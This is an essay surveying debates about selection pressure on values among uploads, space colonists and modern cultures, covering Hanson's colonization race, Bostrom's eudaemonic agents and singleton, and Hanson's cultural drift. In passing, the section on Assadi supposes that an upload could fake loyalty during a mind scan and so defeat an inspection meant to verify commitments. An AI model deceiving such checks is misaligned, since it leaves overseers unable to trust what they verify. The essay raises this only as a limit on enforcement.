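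A 5% penalty is still enough to lose the frontier. If both kinds of colonist set out together, the gap between them widens by a light-year about every 380 years. After some 3,800 years, the faster colonists are a full flight ahead, and the slower ones reach only places that rivals settled about two centuries earlier. A colony that diverts 1% of its resources falls about 36 light-years behind in a million years. Selection at the frontier is therefore weak in any one generation but very strict over thousands of generations, if the frontier lasts that long and nobody changes their habits.

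The slower colonists in this example keep every oasis they reached first, but they lose the chance to settle new ones, so their share of the total falls. In Hanson's full model, colonists also choose how long to wait, how fast to fly and how tough to make their seeds, which gives a determined racer more ways to get ahead.

### After the fire

Most of the colonized universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson also asked what happens there. He assumed that colonists who fall behind through bad luck keep their ancestors' values and try to catch up. They find many of the good oases taken, so each generation stays longer at its oasis before launching, and they accept types of oasis that the leaders ignored. However, they will not tolerate growth below a certain rate. Once a colony has sent off its seeds and used up its best resources, anyone left there wants to leave as soon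 as possible.

Hanson compared the process to a wildfire burning through the "cosmic commons", a phrase that recalls Hardin's pasture. The fire consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks, and a rare sapling that escapes is left in a large, quiet region. Earth might be such a sapling. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light, which is puzzling if advanced civilizations live there and want energy. Hanson suggested that colonists may have passed through long ago and ignored anything that could not support rapid growth, including starlight. If so, astronomers should be able to find a wall of fresh activity at some distance, a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth, and perhaps some of the colonists' wrecked seeds.

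This explanation of the silent sky is ingenious but fragile. Hanson conceded that the most serious omission in his model might be a slower wave of colonists with different values, who would use what the first wave had left. At 79% of the first wave's speed, the slower wave would reach about half the volume that the first did, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. When a reader of the mailing list suggested that mutation would also produce squatters who stay behind, Hanson replied that this sounded plausible and that he had not modelled it. In September of the same year, Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that a lasting wave of colonization would visibly change the places it reached, so the silence strongly suggests that no such wave has come near us. He again cited Hansson and Stuart, this time for the claim that competition pushes colonists towards the fastest feasible growth.

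Hanson listed other gaps in the 1998 model. It leaves out property rights and coordination among colonies, changes in values among people who fall behind, and dangers that could destroy a whole region at once. It also treats the space between the stars as uniform.

In 2008 Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter for general readers. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Frontier colonists would have few luxuries and lives about as hard as those of wild animals or subsistence farmers, though he thought they could still find nobility and happiness. He also allowed that an intense race might favour close cooperation among related colonists, who would agree not to aim for the same oasis. Darwin similarly argued that competition between tribes can reward loyalty within them.

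The chapter's discussion of those who stay behind considerably weakens the case for value erosion. A colony can divert a tiny fraction of its resources to people who remain at the oasis without slowing its descendants much. These people arrived first and can repel invaders, so in time they fill the region with whatever they care about. Hanson called their choices "somewhat arbitrary", because selection at the frontier acts on them only weakly. Speed would then determine the values of the few colonists at the front, while most of the settled universe would reflect values that their ancestors happened to carry along. The settled regions would also not look dead, which makes it harder to explain the silent sky as the aftermath of a colonization wave.

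### Who could stop the race

Hanson's conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned this assumption within days of the paper first appearing in March 1998. He proposed that neighbouring colonists could enforce claims by attacking the descendants of anyone who had seized an oasis illegally. Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch such people would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, and that colonists who stayed ahead of the law might not care about the stigma.

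Dai then considered large regions of colonists with a common ancestry, who might respect one another's claims. Hanson objected that the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions. Dai (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that this pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, so the interiors might remain nearly untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

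Dai's point about borders matters because a region's volume grows faster than its surface. A region ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the border. If Dai was right, a few large regions could protect most of what they hold while racing at the edges. Hanson admitted in this exchange that he could predict behaviour from selection alone only if there were no property rights. If rights could be enforced, behaviour would depend on what colonists valued, which he did not know how to predict.

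By 2008 Hanson had a clearer view of when enforcement could work. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later, richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far enough away, no threat or reward from the centre can reach them in time, so any agreement has to be in place before then. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses one way to make it last: putting a superintelligent guardian on every ship to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The guardian would have to prevent violations because a distant government could not punish them afterwards. This addresses the difficulty Hanson saw in chasing fugitives, but only if every ship carries a guardian and the colonists cannot tamper with it.

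### How little a patient rival may lose

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that good values need not lose the race even without enforcement. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations starting to colonize space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand as aggressively as the Locusts until there is nothing left to reach, and only then turn to making people happy.

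To do this, each Eudaimonian probe has to carry instructions for what to do after the race. A probe already needs vast amounts of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the random differences caused by dust or the spacing of stars. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end before this gap grows large enough to matter, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Shulman added that computers can check copies of their instructions against one another, which makes mutation much rarer than in living things.

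This is a strong reply to the claim that colonists must lose the frontier if they value anything besides speed. In the invented example above, the colonists who fell 5% behind spent half their resources on other ends during the race. They would have kept up if they had postponed that spending. The reply does not work for colonists who cannot postpone acting on their values, such as those who will not strip an inhabited world for fuel. It also requires great self-control, since colonists must behave like Locusts for perhaps billions of years and still keep their other values.

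How much would be left at the end depends on how much faster colonists can spread by burning more resources. If they have to burn most of a galaxy to keep up with Carlsmith's locusts, they will have little left there for anything else. Shulman expected the incentive to burn resources to fade as the last galaxies filled up. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so colonists would reach much of the territory late, when few places are left to race towards.

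Armstrong and Sandberg, at Oxford, argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization spread across one star system could launch probes to the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy. In their plan, probes fly straight to other galaxies, copy themselves there, and then settle the surrounding stars. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) contrasted this with Hanson's model, in which colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. At 10 light-years a hop, crossing our galaxy takes about 10,000 generations. Direct launches to other galaxies involve only a few generations, so whoever launches the first probes largely determines the values of everyone who follows.

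Sandberg acknowledged that the earlier plan was not designed for a race, so he calculated what racing would cost. Suppose a civilization turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The speed of the probes, as a fraction of the speed of light, is then

√(1 − f²)

If half the resources become probes, the probes fly at 87% of the speed of light. If only a tenth do, each kilogram of probe gets nine times as much energy, but its speed rises by only about 15%, to 99.5% of the speed of light. Collisions with dust and gas also limit speed. Sandberg concluded that even the fastest feasible expansion would use only a very small part of the resources it reached.

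He made an important exception for rivals that have already reached the highest possible speed. They can still launch more probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one will happen to arrive first, and this could in principle use up any amount of resources. He also agreed with Hanson about the danger of losing contact. If colonists leave under bad rules, or none, nobody will be able to correct them later, and the resulting conflicts could waste most of the universe's resources.

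## Bostrom in 2004: evolution could remove everything we value

Hanson worked out what competition would favour among uploads and space colonists. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used Hanson's results to attack the more general belief that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things. He circulated a draft of "The Future of Human Evolution" in May 2001 and published it in 2004. In it he called this belief the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best. People who hold this view can point out that life began with simple replicators and went on to produce minds, language and reason, and that in the last few centuries billions of people have become healthier and richer.

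Bostrom had two objections. The first was that our past success may be due to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life appears, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder would then live on one of the few lucky planets and look back on a long run of success, so we can infer little about the odds from our own. His second objection, which takes up most of the paper, was that a good trend can end even if it was nearly inevitable up to now.

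Bostrom described two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and productive while everything we care about disappears. He did not predict either one, but argued that we have no strong reason to think evolution will avoid them by default, so we should be agnostic.

### Outsourcing and drudgery

In one of these futures, uploads begin to outsource their mental functions. An upload finds it cheaper to rent time on a specialized arithmetic module than to do her accounts herself. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words and an executive module to manage her life according to her goals. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so the pressure to conform to that standard grows. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete the uploads who still do things for themselves.

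The result could be a brilliant and wealthy civilization of modules and networks of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compared these networks to corporations, which most people think have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. For him, the catastrophe would be that "there would be nobody there to benefit" from the wealth. He did not mind machines replacing biological humans, since he thought a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

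Kaj Sotala made a similar argument in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), using an experiment from the 1960s as an analogy. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved some of the product to a fresh tube. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, so strands that lost the genes for infection were copied faster. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Sotala feared that technology would similarly remove the constraints that make human traits useful, and that people who shed those traits would outcompete the rest.

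The analogy shows how a function can disappear once something else supplies it, but not that consciousness is such a function. Bostrom conceded that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because each module has to fit the others. Readers of a mailing list where he announced the paper disagreed about whether consciousness is a handicap. Jeff Medina pointed out that blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people. Michael Wilson answered that human subjective experience depends on poor insight into our own minds, so a mind designed without that limitation would make better use of the same computing power. Neither had evidence from actual uploads. But consciousness could disappear even if it is not a handicap, because if it also brings no advantage, selection will not preserve it as uploads replace one module with another.

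In Bostrom's other future, workers remain conscious but have no fun. He listed humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting among the activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning. The dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but future conditions might reward only constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Hanson had expected uploads to keep whatever leisure made them work better, which would guarantee them rest but not the activities Bostrom listed.

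Bostrom called those who remain conscious and keep such interests "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. In both of his futures, agents who care only about fitness outcompete them.

### Why the present may mislead

Bostrom argued that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning they no longer maximize the number of descendants people have. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Like Charles Galton Darwin, Bostrom expected selection to bring preferences back into equilibrium if technology and society stayed as they were. He thought culture might do this faster than genes could, and gave the Hutterites, a religious group with very large families, as an example.

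Humans reproduce slowly, which also holds numbers down, but uploads would not have this limit, and no economy could keep up with unlimited copying. Even if people spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their territory would grow only with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year, it would grow eightfold. A population growing at 1% a year would multiply about 21,000 times over the same period, and uploads who doubled their numbers every month would do so in less than fifteen months. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues more simply that exponential reproduction cannot continue because every individual takes up some space.

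Bostrom concluded that Malthus could still be right. If uploads copied themselves freely, average income would fall, and a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Copying has to slow down at some point, but either poverty or a law could slow it. Bostrom therefore made his prediction conditional on there being no social limits on reproduction.

### Art as advertisement

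One might hope that art and play will survive because they impress others. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a fit bird can grow and carry one. Human poetry, dancing and jokes may partly serve the same purpose. Poor, competitive uploads would still need to show potential partners and employers what they can do.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that this will save what we value. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads do not need mates to reproduce. They might also find more efficient ways to prove their abilities. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than a Rolex, and if an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly, the upload would not need a virtuoso performance to prove its skill. Finally, a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the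 American Northwest, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed for status by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

The argument about auditing is the strongest of these because it applies to any quality an inspector can measure. It is weaker where the audience enjoys the display, as at a concert, where people come to hear the music as well as to judge the pianist's skill. But that enjoyment is one of the eudaemonic values at risk, so it cannot protect art unless something else protects the audience.

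### Extinction and a falling share

Bostrom distinguished two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, fitness-maximizers gradually take over what eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps without declining in number, but their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking.

He also called the second outcome a disaster, because fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. This judgement depends on the view that many flourishing lives are much better than a few. Someone who mainly wants art and friendship to continue somewhere could accept a small, secure population that has both.

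A falling share need not even mean fewer resources. Suppose robots without feelings make an economy ten times as large and end up owning 80% of it. The eudaemonic agents' share has fallen from 100% to 20%, but they own twice as much as before. Bostrom similarly wrote later in the paper that non-eudaemonic agents can be useful and that the goal is to maximize the resources eudaemonic agents hold. By that standard, a falling share is a disaster only if eudaemonic agents could have had the resources that went to others.

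### Markets and their limits

If people value eudaemonic lives, they might simply pay for them, in the way that people now spend part of their income on holidays and save the rest. Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might still fail to protect these lives:

- Property rights may fail. Powerful fitness-maximizers could rob eudaemonic agents, either openly or by influencing legislation. Eudaemonic agents could rob them back, but they would probably lose more than they gained because they are less productive. And even perfect enforcement would not protect territory in space that nobody owns yet.
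- Values may drift, if more eudaemonic agents or their offspring lose their tastes than others acquire them.
- A flourishing population in the far future may be a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they paid. A million people might all want it to exist, but each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend the money on other things.

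The last reason applies only to people who want others to lead such lives in the distant future. People who dance because they like dancing have no incentive to leave it to someone else. The risk to property is more serious because it threatens even eudaemonic agents who save carefully and never change their minds.

### Changing what evolution rewards

Bostrom saw only two possible solutions. One was to prevent fitness-maximizing types from ever appearing. Checking copies for errors would not be enough, because new types could still arise when uploads learn, grow or combine modules. Preventing that might require a static society that forbids experiment. Bostrom also saw no ethical way to remove the people alive today who would already choose to multiply.

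The other option was to change the fitness function, the set of conditions that determines which types increase. Laws and customs already affect these conditions, so Bostrom denied that changing them deliberately would amount to helping the weak. He preferred taxing outsourcing to banning it, because it would be very productive for some tasks. Suppose each outsourcing upload has £110 a year to spend on copying itself, each eudaemonic upload has £100, and there are equal numbers of each. A tax of £5 on each outsourcer, paid to a eudaemonic upload, leaves both with £105, so neither type outgrows the other.

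Selection between countries can undo what the tax achieves within one. If a neighbouring country has only outsourcers and no such tax, each of its uploads has £110 to spend on copies, so its population grows faster. Bostrom added that a country which foresaw this might give up its eudaemonic policies before it had fallen behind.

Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It would have no outside competitors, so it could sacrifice productivity without losing to them. To keep control of distant colonies, it could send out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay colonization until it knew how to do this reliably.

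### Whether a singleton is necessary

Bostrom himself described another way for eudaemonic agents to survive. In a general war over resources, he expected coalitions to compete for allies among both eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers, rather than divide strictly between the two. If advanced minds could prove, perhaps by letting others scan them, that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents would secure good terms from the eventual winners, who could not later break the agreement.

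Bostrom called this a costly and risky detour, and said the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton. But the passage shows that eudaemonic agents could survive even if nobody had planned a world order to protect them.

Bostrom used the word "singleton" broadly. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counted a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and even a moral code whose followers favour one another so consistently that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. He wrote that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. If controlling evolution is such a problem, then it is nearly true by definition that solving it takes a singleton. This implies that piecemeal efforts will fail, but it gives very little guidance on what institution to build.

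Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could each, in principle, stop competition from determining the future. As an example of coordination, he describes the fishermen of Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. Rival powers might bind themselves by putting large sums in escrow or by jointly building robots to enforce their treaties.

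Such commitments are only as reliable as the technology behind them. Assadi cites the winner of a 2015 programming contest, who wrote nuclear inspection software that looked harmless but could certify an object with very little fissile material as a weapon. An upload might similarly learn to fake loyalty during a mind scan, which would undermine Bostrom's permanent alliances.

A strong advantage for defenders is the clearest alternative to a singleton because it does not require agreement. Before long sea voyages became possible, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Eudaemonic agents who could hold their territory against any attack could likewise survive without matching their rivals' productivity, but their share would still fall if rivals claimed everything else. Bostrom's case for a singleton is therefore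 stronger for those who mind a falling share as much as he did.

Assadi also points out that anyone who thinks competition will prevail if all three safeguards are absent can calculate a minimum probability that it will prevail. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, the chance that all three are absent is one in eight. This is not the probability of Bostrom's dystopias, because a future that nobody chose could still be good.

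### A permanent tyranny

Bostrom warned that a singleton might become a global and permanent oppressive regime. In 2005 he explained why this would be worse than one bad state among many. A badly governed state may fall behind its rivals, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. None of these would help under a bad singleton.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that dictatorships depend on finding successors who share their founders' beliefs. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn tends to weaken those beliefs. He therefore concluded on Econlib (2005) that the great political danger was "movement in the direction of world government". On Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least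 another thousand at 5%, but admitted that this involved guesswork. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that citizens of a world government could not escape bad policies by moving abroad. *Singleton*, a blog post, expects a world government to reduce most large risks, with the important exception of a stable global tyranny with mass surveillance.

Even a well-meaning singleton might decay. Assadi mentions Hanson's suggestion that a world government without competitors could "rot", as old firms and legal systems often do. Bostrom answered that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it, so that some could learn from the failures of others. But that depends on rulers who will tolerate unflattering comparisons, which a tyrant has strong reasons to suppress.

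The rivalry that threatens eudaemonic values in Bostrom's scenarios also limits tyranny in Caplan's account, and a singleton would end both effects. Bostrom gave no probability for his dystopias to compare with Caplan's 5%, and he left open the separate question of whether anyone should try to create a singleton now.

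## Hanson's dream time: today's values as a brief exception

Bostrom thought that human preferences no longer matched what evolution favors. In his 2009 blog post *This is the Dream Time*, Robin Hanson treated this mismatch as the defining feature of the present. He argued that people today act on false beliefs and non-adaptive values more than anyone before them did or anyone after them will. A value is non-adaptive if pursuing it lowers a person's fitness, which in the post mostly means how many children they have.

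Hanson took the name "dream time" from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which events in the dreamtime establish the values and laws of society. He thought our era might have similarly lasting effects. People's decisions now about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or "rampaging robots" could permanently change their descendants' options. Scott Alexander borrowed the term "dream time" in 2014.

### Poor, rich and poor again

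The essay compares the present with the distant past, when people lived by hunting and gathering, and with a distant future in which our descendants have spread through space and redesigned their minds and bodies.

| | Distant ancestors | The present | Distant descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Near subsistence | Far above subsistence and rising | Near subsistence |
| Growth and discovery | Slow | Very fast | Slow, with little left to discover |
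| Contact between cultures | Rare | Constant, in one global economy | Rare |
| Beliefs | Often false, seldom harmful | Often false, with large effects | Mostly accurate |
| Behaviour | Mostly adaptive | Often non-adaptive | Mostly adaptive |

Keynes had expected abundance to last once people reached it. Hanson argued that it could not, because total income cannot outgrow population forever. If income doubled just once a century, it would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. (At that pace, income would have grown by a factor of 10^70 in about 23,000 years.)

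This arithmetic shows that growth must end, but not that poverty must follow. A population that stopped growing when its income did could stay rich, as Mill had hoped. Much like Charles Galton Darwin, Hanson expected poverty because he thought a fertile minority would eventually outnumber everyone else. Hanson named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, and thought that only strong central controls could stop such groups from outgrowing the economy.

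Hanson added that these poor descendants would be "basically happy". He gave no argument for this, and being well adapted would not guarantee it, since fear and pain also help animals survive. But poor people need not be miserable. Hanson himself described foragers living near subsistence who listened to stories and watched dances around the campfire. Some of the activities that Bostrom feared losing have existed among very poor people, so low income alone would not end them.

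In papers from the 1990s, Hanson forecast what competition would do to the values of uploads and space colonists. In his 2009 essay, he treats adaptive behaviour as the normal condition and today's values as the exception that needs explaining. Part of his argument is therefore about living people, which makes it easier to check than a forecast about the far future. Most people in rich countries could afford more children than they have, so Hanson is right that they are not maximizing their descendants. But whether they are an exception depends on what comes next, because a way of life that is unusual at first can last, as farming did.

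### Why people can afford their illusions

Wealth is the most important of the seven reasons Hanson gave. A rich person can act on a foolish belief for decades and still live long and comfortably, whereas a forager had much less to fall back on. Hanson also thought people had evolved to invest in allies and reputation in good times, because few physical goods would last until bad times. The whole modern era is a good time by our ancestors' standards, so people spend heavily on leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism.

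Other reasons concern self-deception. Hanson believes that people often hold beliefs because doing so makes a good impression. For example, they think they pay doctors to make their relatives well, when they are largely showing that they care. He argued that such illusions suited our ancestors' conditions better than they suit ours. He also thought that abstract reasoning about distant things had evolved more for show than practical reasoning about things close at hand. In a large, connected world, people have to rely on abstract reasoning more often.

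Technology has also strengthened influences that people once met only occasionally. Foragers took drugs and heard music in fairly safe settings, so they had little need to guard against their effects on judgement. Now drugs are cheap, music is always available, and professionals produce far more persuasive stories and arguments than a small band could. Hanson's last reason is that knowledge has grown so fast that many people think anything is possible, and so hesitate to call any belief a delusion.

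Most of these reasons explain how people come to hold odd beliefs. Wealth is more important for an argument about selection, because it keeps those beliefs from ruining the people who hold them.

Hanson also grouped mistakes and preferences together. Someone who buys medicine that doesn't make her healthier has failed by her own standards, whereas someone who stops at one child to have time to paint has made no factual error, although she too will leave fewer descendants. Hanson expected our descendants to shake their heads at both, and to be amazed by democracy, which he thought gave more weight to the median voter's passing thoughts than to experts' considered opinions.

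Hanson qualified his view of art in a 2010 post called *DreamTime*. The psychologist Paul Bloom had suggested that stories give pleasure by hijacking mental systems that evolved for real events. Hanson replied that foragers also spent much of their time on stories and would have evolved a resistance to them if that time had been wasted. If he was right, art has a function, and a return to adaptive behaviour might reduce it without ending it.

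### The Hutterites and their successors

The Hutterites are a Christian group who hold property in common and live in farming colonies, mainly in western Canada and the northern United States. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer studied them in the early 1950s and found that married women past childbearing age had averaged more than ten children. The group grew almost entirely through births, from about 440 people in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, doubling roughly every 16 years.

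Hutterite fertility had been falling for decades by the time Hanson wrote. Later researchers found that women were marrying at older ages and more were using birth control. By the end of the twentieth century, they were having roughly five children each. There were close to 50,000 Hutterites by about 2010, so their numbers had doubled about every 24 years since 1950.

These figures support Hanson's claim that some groups grow much faster than their neighbours. They give less support to his forecast, which requires such growth to continue until it overtakes the economy. Hutterite fertility halved in about two generations even though the colonies remained separate and devout. Each colony also feeds and houses all its children, so parents had less financial reason than most to limit their families. Fertility has also fallen in Utah, where a large share of the population is Mormon, from about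 two and a half children per woman in 2009 to below two in the early 2020s.

In the later essay *Our Big Oops*, Hanson relies instead on the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). He writes that both groups have been doubling every twenty years and could dominate the world within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right for the Amish, who would need a little over fourteen doublings, or less than 300 years, to grow from 400,000 to eight billion.

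Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, who by his account doubled just as fast for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. But the Christians gained many of their members by converting their neighbours, whereas few outsiders join the Amish. The Amish also depend on other people for hospitals, manufactured goods and military defence. If they were most of the population, they would have to take on this work themselves, which might change how they live.

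The forecast would hold if even one fertile group kept its large families, and the Amish have kept theirs for more than a century in a rich country. They are therefore much better evidence than the Hutterites, although a century is short compared with the million years in Hanson's calculation.

### From dream time to cultural drift

In the 2009 essay, Hanson treated the present as a single era, but he later described how values change within it. In *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019), he argued that people who feel safe return to the status contests of small bands, in which charm, wit and taste count for more than useful skills. He gave Versailles and Google as examples. In *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk* (2021), he proposed that people evolved to judge their rank by their absolute wealth. This worked while most societies were about equally poor, but now almost everyone in a rich country feels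 like a member of the elite. He thought this feeling could explain why violence has declined and people care about a wider circle of others, since high-ranking animals tend to keep the peace within their group.

If so, some of the changes people are proudest of began with people misjudging their rank. Hanson offered no direct test of this. The idea is also hard to reconcile with how much people in rich countries still compare themselves with their neighbours, though he limited his claim to rank in society at large.

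In September 2024, Hanson wrote that he had come close to an important idea in his 2009 essay but missed it. He had noticed that the world had fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection. But he had let himself be distracted by delusions, had not noticed that cultures were changing faster from within, and had not thought much about how the effects would develop during the era. He also had not considered how painful a return to strong selection might be.

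Hanson now calls this problem cultural drift. He told The Generalist in *Modern Meditations* (2025) that he had worked on falling birth rates for about eight months before deciding that the underlying problem was culture. Fisher had blamed falling births among able people on a society that promotes small families, whereas Hanson blames norms that most of the world now shares.

Hanson's argument begins with people copying one another's behaviour, often without knowing why it works. If a community's habits serve it badly, it shrinks or its neighbours replace it, so useful habits accumulate. He argues that this process needs many different cultures, strong selection between them, and conditions and norms that change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

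In Hanson's account, the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which resisted change and often faced war, famine and disease. Population took about a thousand years to double. National cultures then absorbed the peasant ones, and an international elite culture has since absorbed most of the national ones. Cultures now hardly ever die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. People also admire activists who change deep values for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*) that by the time people reach old age, even their culture's deepest values seem to them to have changed.

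The more cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a norm that suits some new condition. Suppose, for illustration, that one culture in a thousand happens to have such a norm. Among 100,000 cultures, about a hundred will have it, and it can spread from them. Among a hundred cultures, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any has it.

Hanson thinks only some habits are drifting. A firm can try a new production method on its own, and if the method fails, only that firm suffers. Norms about marriage, schooling and children are harder to vary because they depend on what other people do. A couple who want to marry at nineteen and start a large family may struggle if employers expect degrees and all their friends are still single.

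Without strong selection, such norms can change at random or shift back towards inclinations that farming cultures had suppressed. Hanson thinks this shift back is why modern people have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity than farmers did, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility.

Falling fertility is his clearest evidence, but it has other possible causes. Hanson's *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine ways once useful habits may now misfire. For example, pensions provide the security in old age that children once did, and people who pursue status spend longer in education. Such changes could lower fertility without any drift in values. Weak selection would then explain only why fertility stays low.

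Hanson asked five AI language models how much faster healthy cultural evolution would correct these misfires. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take about 275. These are guesses, since nobody has measured how quickly misfires were corrected in either period. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whose rival explanation blames the costs of modern family life, admits the puzzle is unsolved, according to The Freedom Frequency.

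Hanson now fears cultural drift, in which too little competition lets a culture's values wander until the culture fails. Bostrom had the more usual fear, that competition would remove what people value. In 2009 Hanson expected the dream time to end when growing populations used up the wealth. In his later account, population falls first and innovation nearly stops, and then insular, fertile groups take over. Once these groups are rich and peaceful, they form a new shared culture and begin to drift in turn. He told The Generalist that ours might be the first of perhaps half a dozen world cultures, so the present may not be a unique exception.

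### Whether adaptive values are good values

Hanson's critics ask why anyone should want adaptive values, since bacteria are well adapted and a culture can spread by conquest and cruelty. Hanson does not claim that whatever survives is good. He told The Generalist that some morals help the cultures that hold them to win, but that he knows of no objective way to agree on which morals are right. In *Our Big Oops* he gives a practical reason to want adaptive values. Maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their distant descendants needs those descendants to exist.

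This reason applies only to people with goals of that kind. A nurse who wants to relieve her patients' pain can succeed even if her culture vanishes in three centuries. Survival is necessary for many long-term goals, but it isn't enough to achieve them. Someone who wants open inquiry to last, for example, gains nothing if her descendants survive by giving it up.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has stopped having children, natural selection is working as it should. Hanson urged his audience to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he named, such as liberal values and centuries of innovation, matter mainly to people inside the culture. The response suggests that he could simply have said that illiberal cultures are growing, that ours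 is shrinking, and that this is bad.

The objection is a good one, but Hanson also tries to explain why the culture is shrinking, and his theory predicts that other shared norms will go wrong too. If he is right, a successful campaign for larger families would not stop the process that made families small.

By 2026 Hanson had an answer from the insider's point of view. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he writes that "survival is a package deal". He lists democracy, pacifism, gender equality, open inquiry and opposition to beating children as features of today's culture that were rare in earlier ones, and argues that people who want them to last must combine them with habits that keep a culture going. He thus treats adaptation as a limit on what people can preserve rather than as a goal.

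Some of the values Hanson wants to keep may themselves reduce fitness. He told The Generalist that gender equality is one factor in low fertility, along with longer schooling, weaker religion and later marriage. If a culture cannot have both equality and enough children, the combination he recommends is impossible. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson and largely accepts his diagnosis, suggests that his reasoning may be circular, because he wants to protect parts of modern culture from natural selection but also blames the culture's decline on its escape from selection. His position avoids this problem only if equality and inquiry can be separated from whatever lowers fertility, and he has not shown that they can.

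*Considerations on Cultural Drift* also doubts that replacement would be so terrible. Many open-minded people descend from strict religious groups, and monasteries have preserved learning through bad times before. The paper is even more sceptical about the forecast that innovation will collapse. Hanson relies on models in which new ideas depend on the number of people, but Charles Jones, who built one of them, says its results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research. Hanson accepts that cheap, human-level AI could replace the missing people, but he doubts it will arrive in time.

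Hanson's disagreement with Bryan Caplan depends on what it means for a culture to win. The two interviewed each other for Caplan's *Hanson-Caplan*. One reader commented that Caplan assumed Western culture was winning because it was better, while Hanson expected fertile religious groups to replace it. Both could be right for a time, if Western culture gains converts while those groups grow by having children. In the long run, much depends on how many of those children stay in the religious groups.

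The possible remedies are unappealing. Hanson grants that more poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but they would do severe harm. Dividing the world into many insular cultures might also help, though it would slow innovation and be hard to enforce. He would prefer to let capitalism run most areas of life, or to let betting markets guide communities by estimating how well those communities will survive. But *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that people recoil from mixing profit with marriage and child-rearing, and that they remember the harm done when governments last tried to make their populations fitter.

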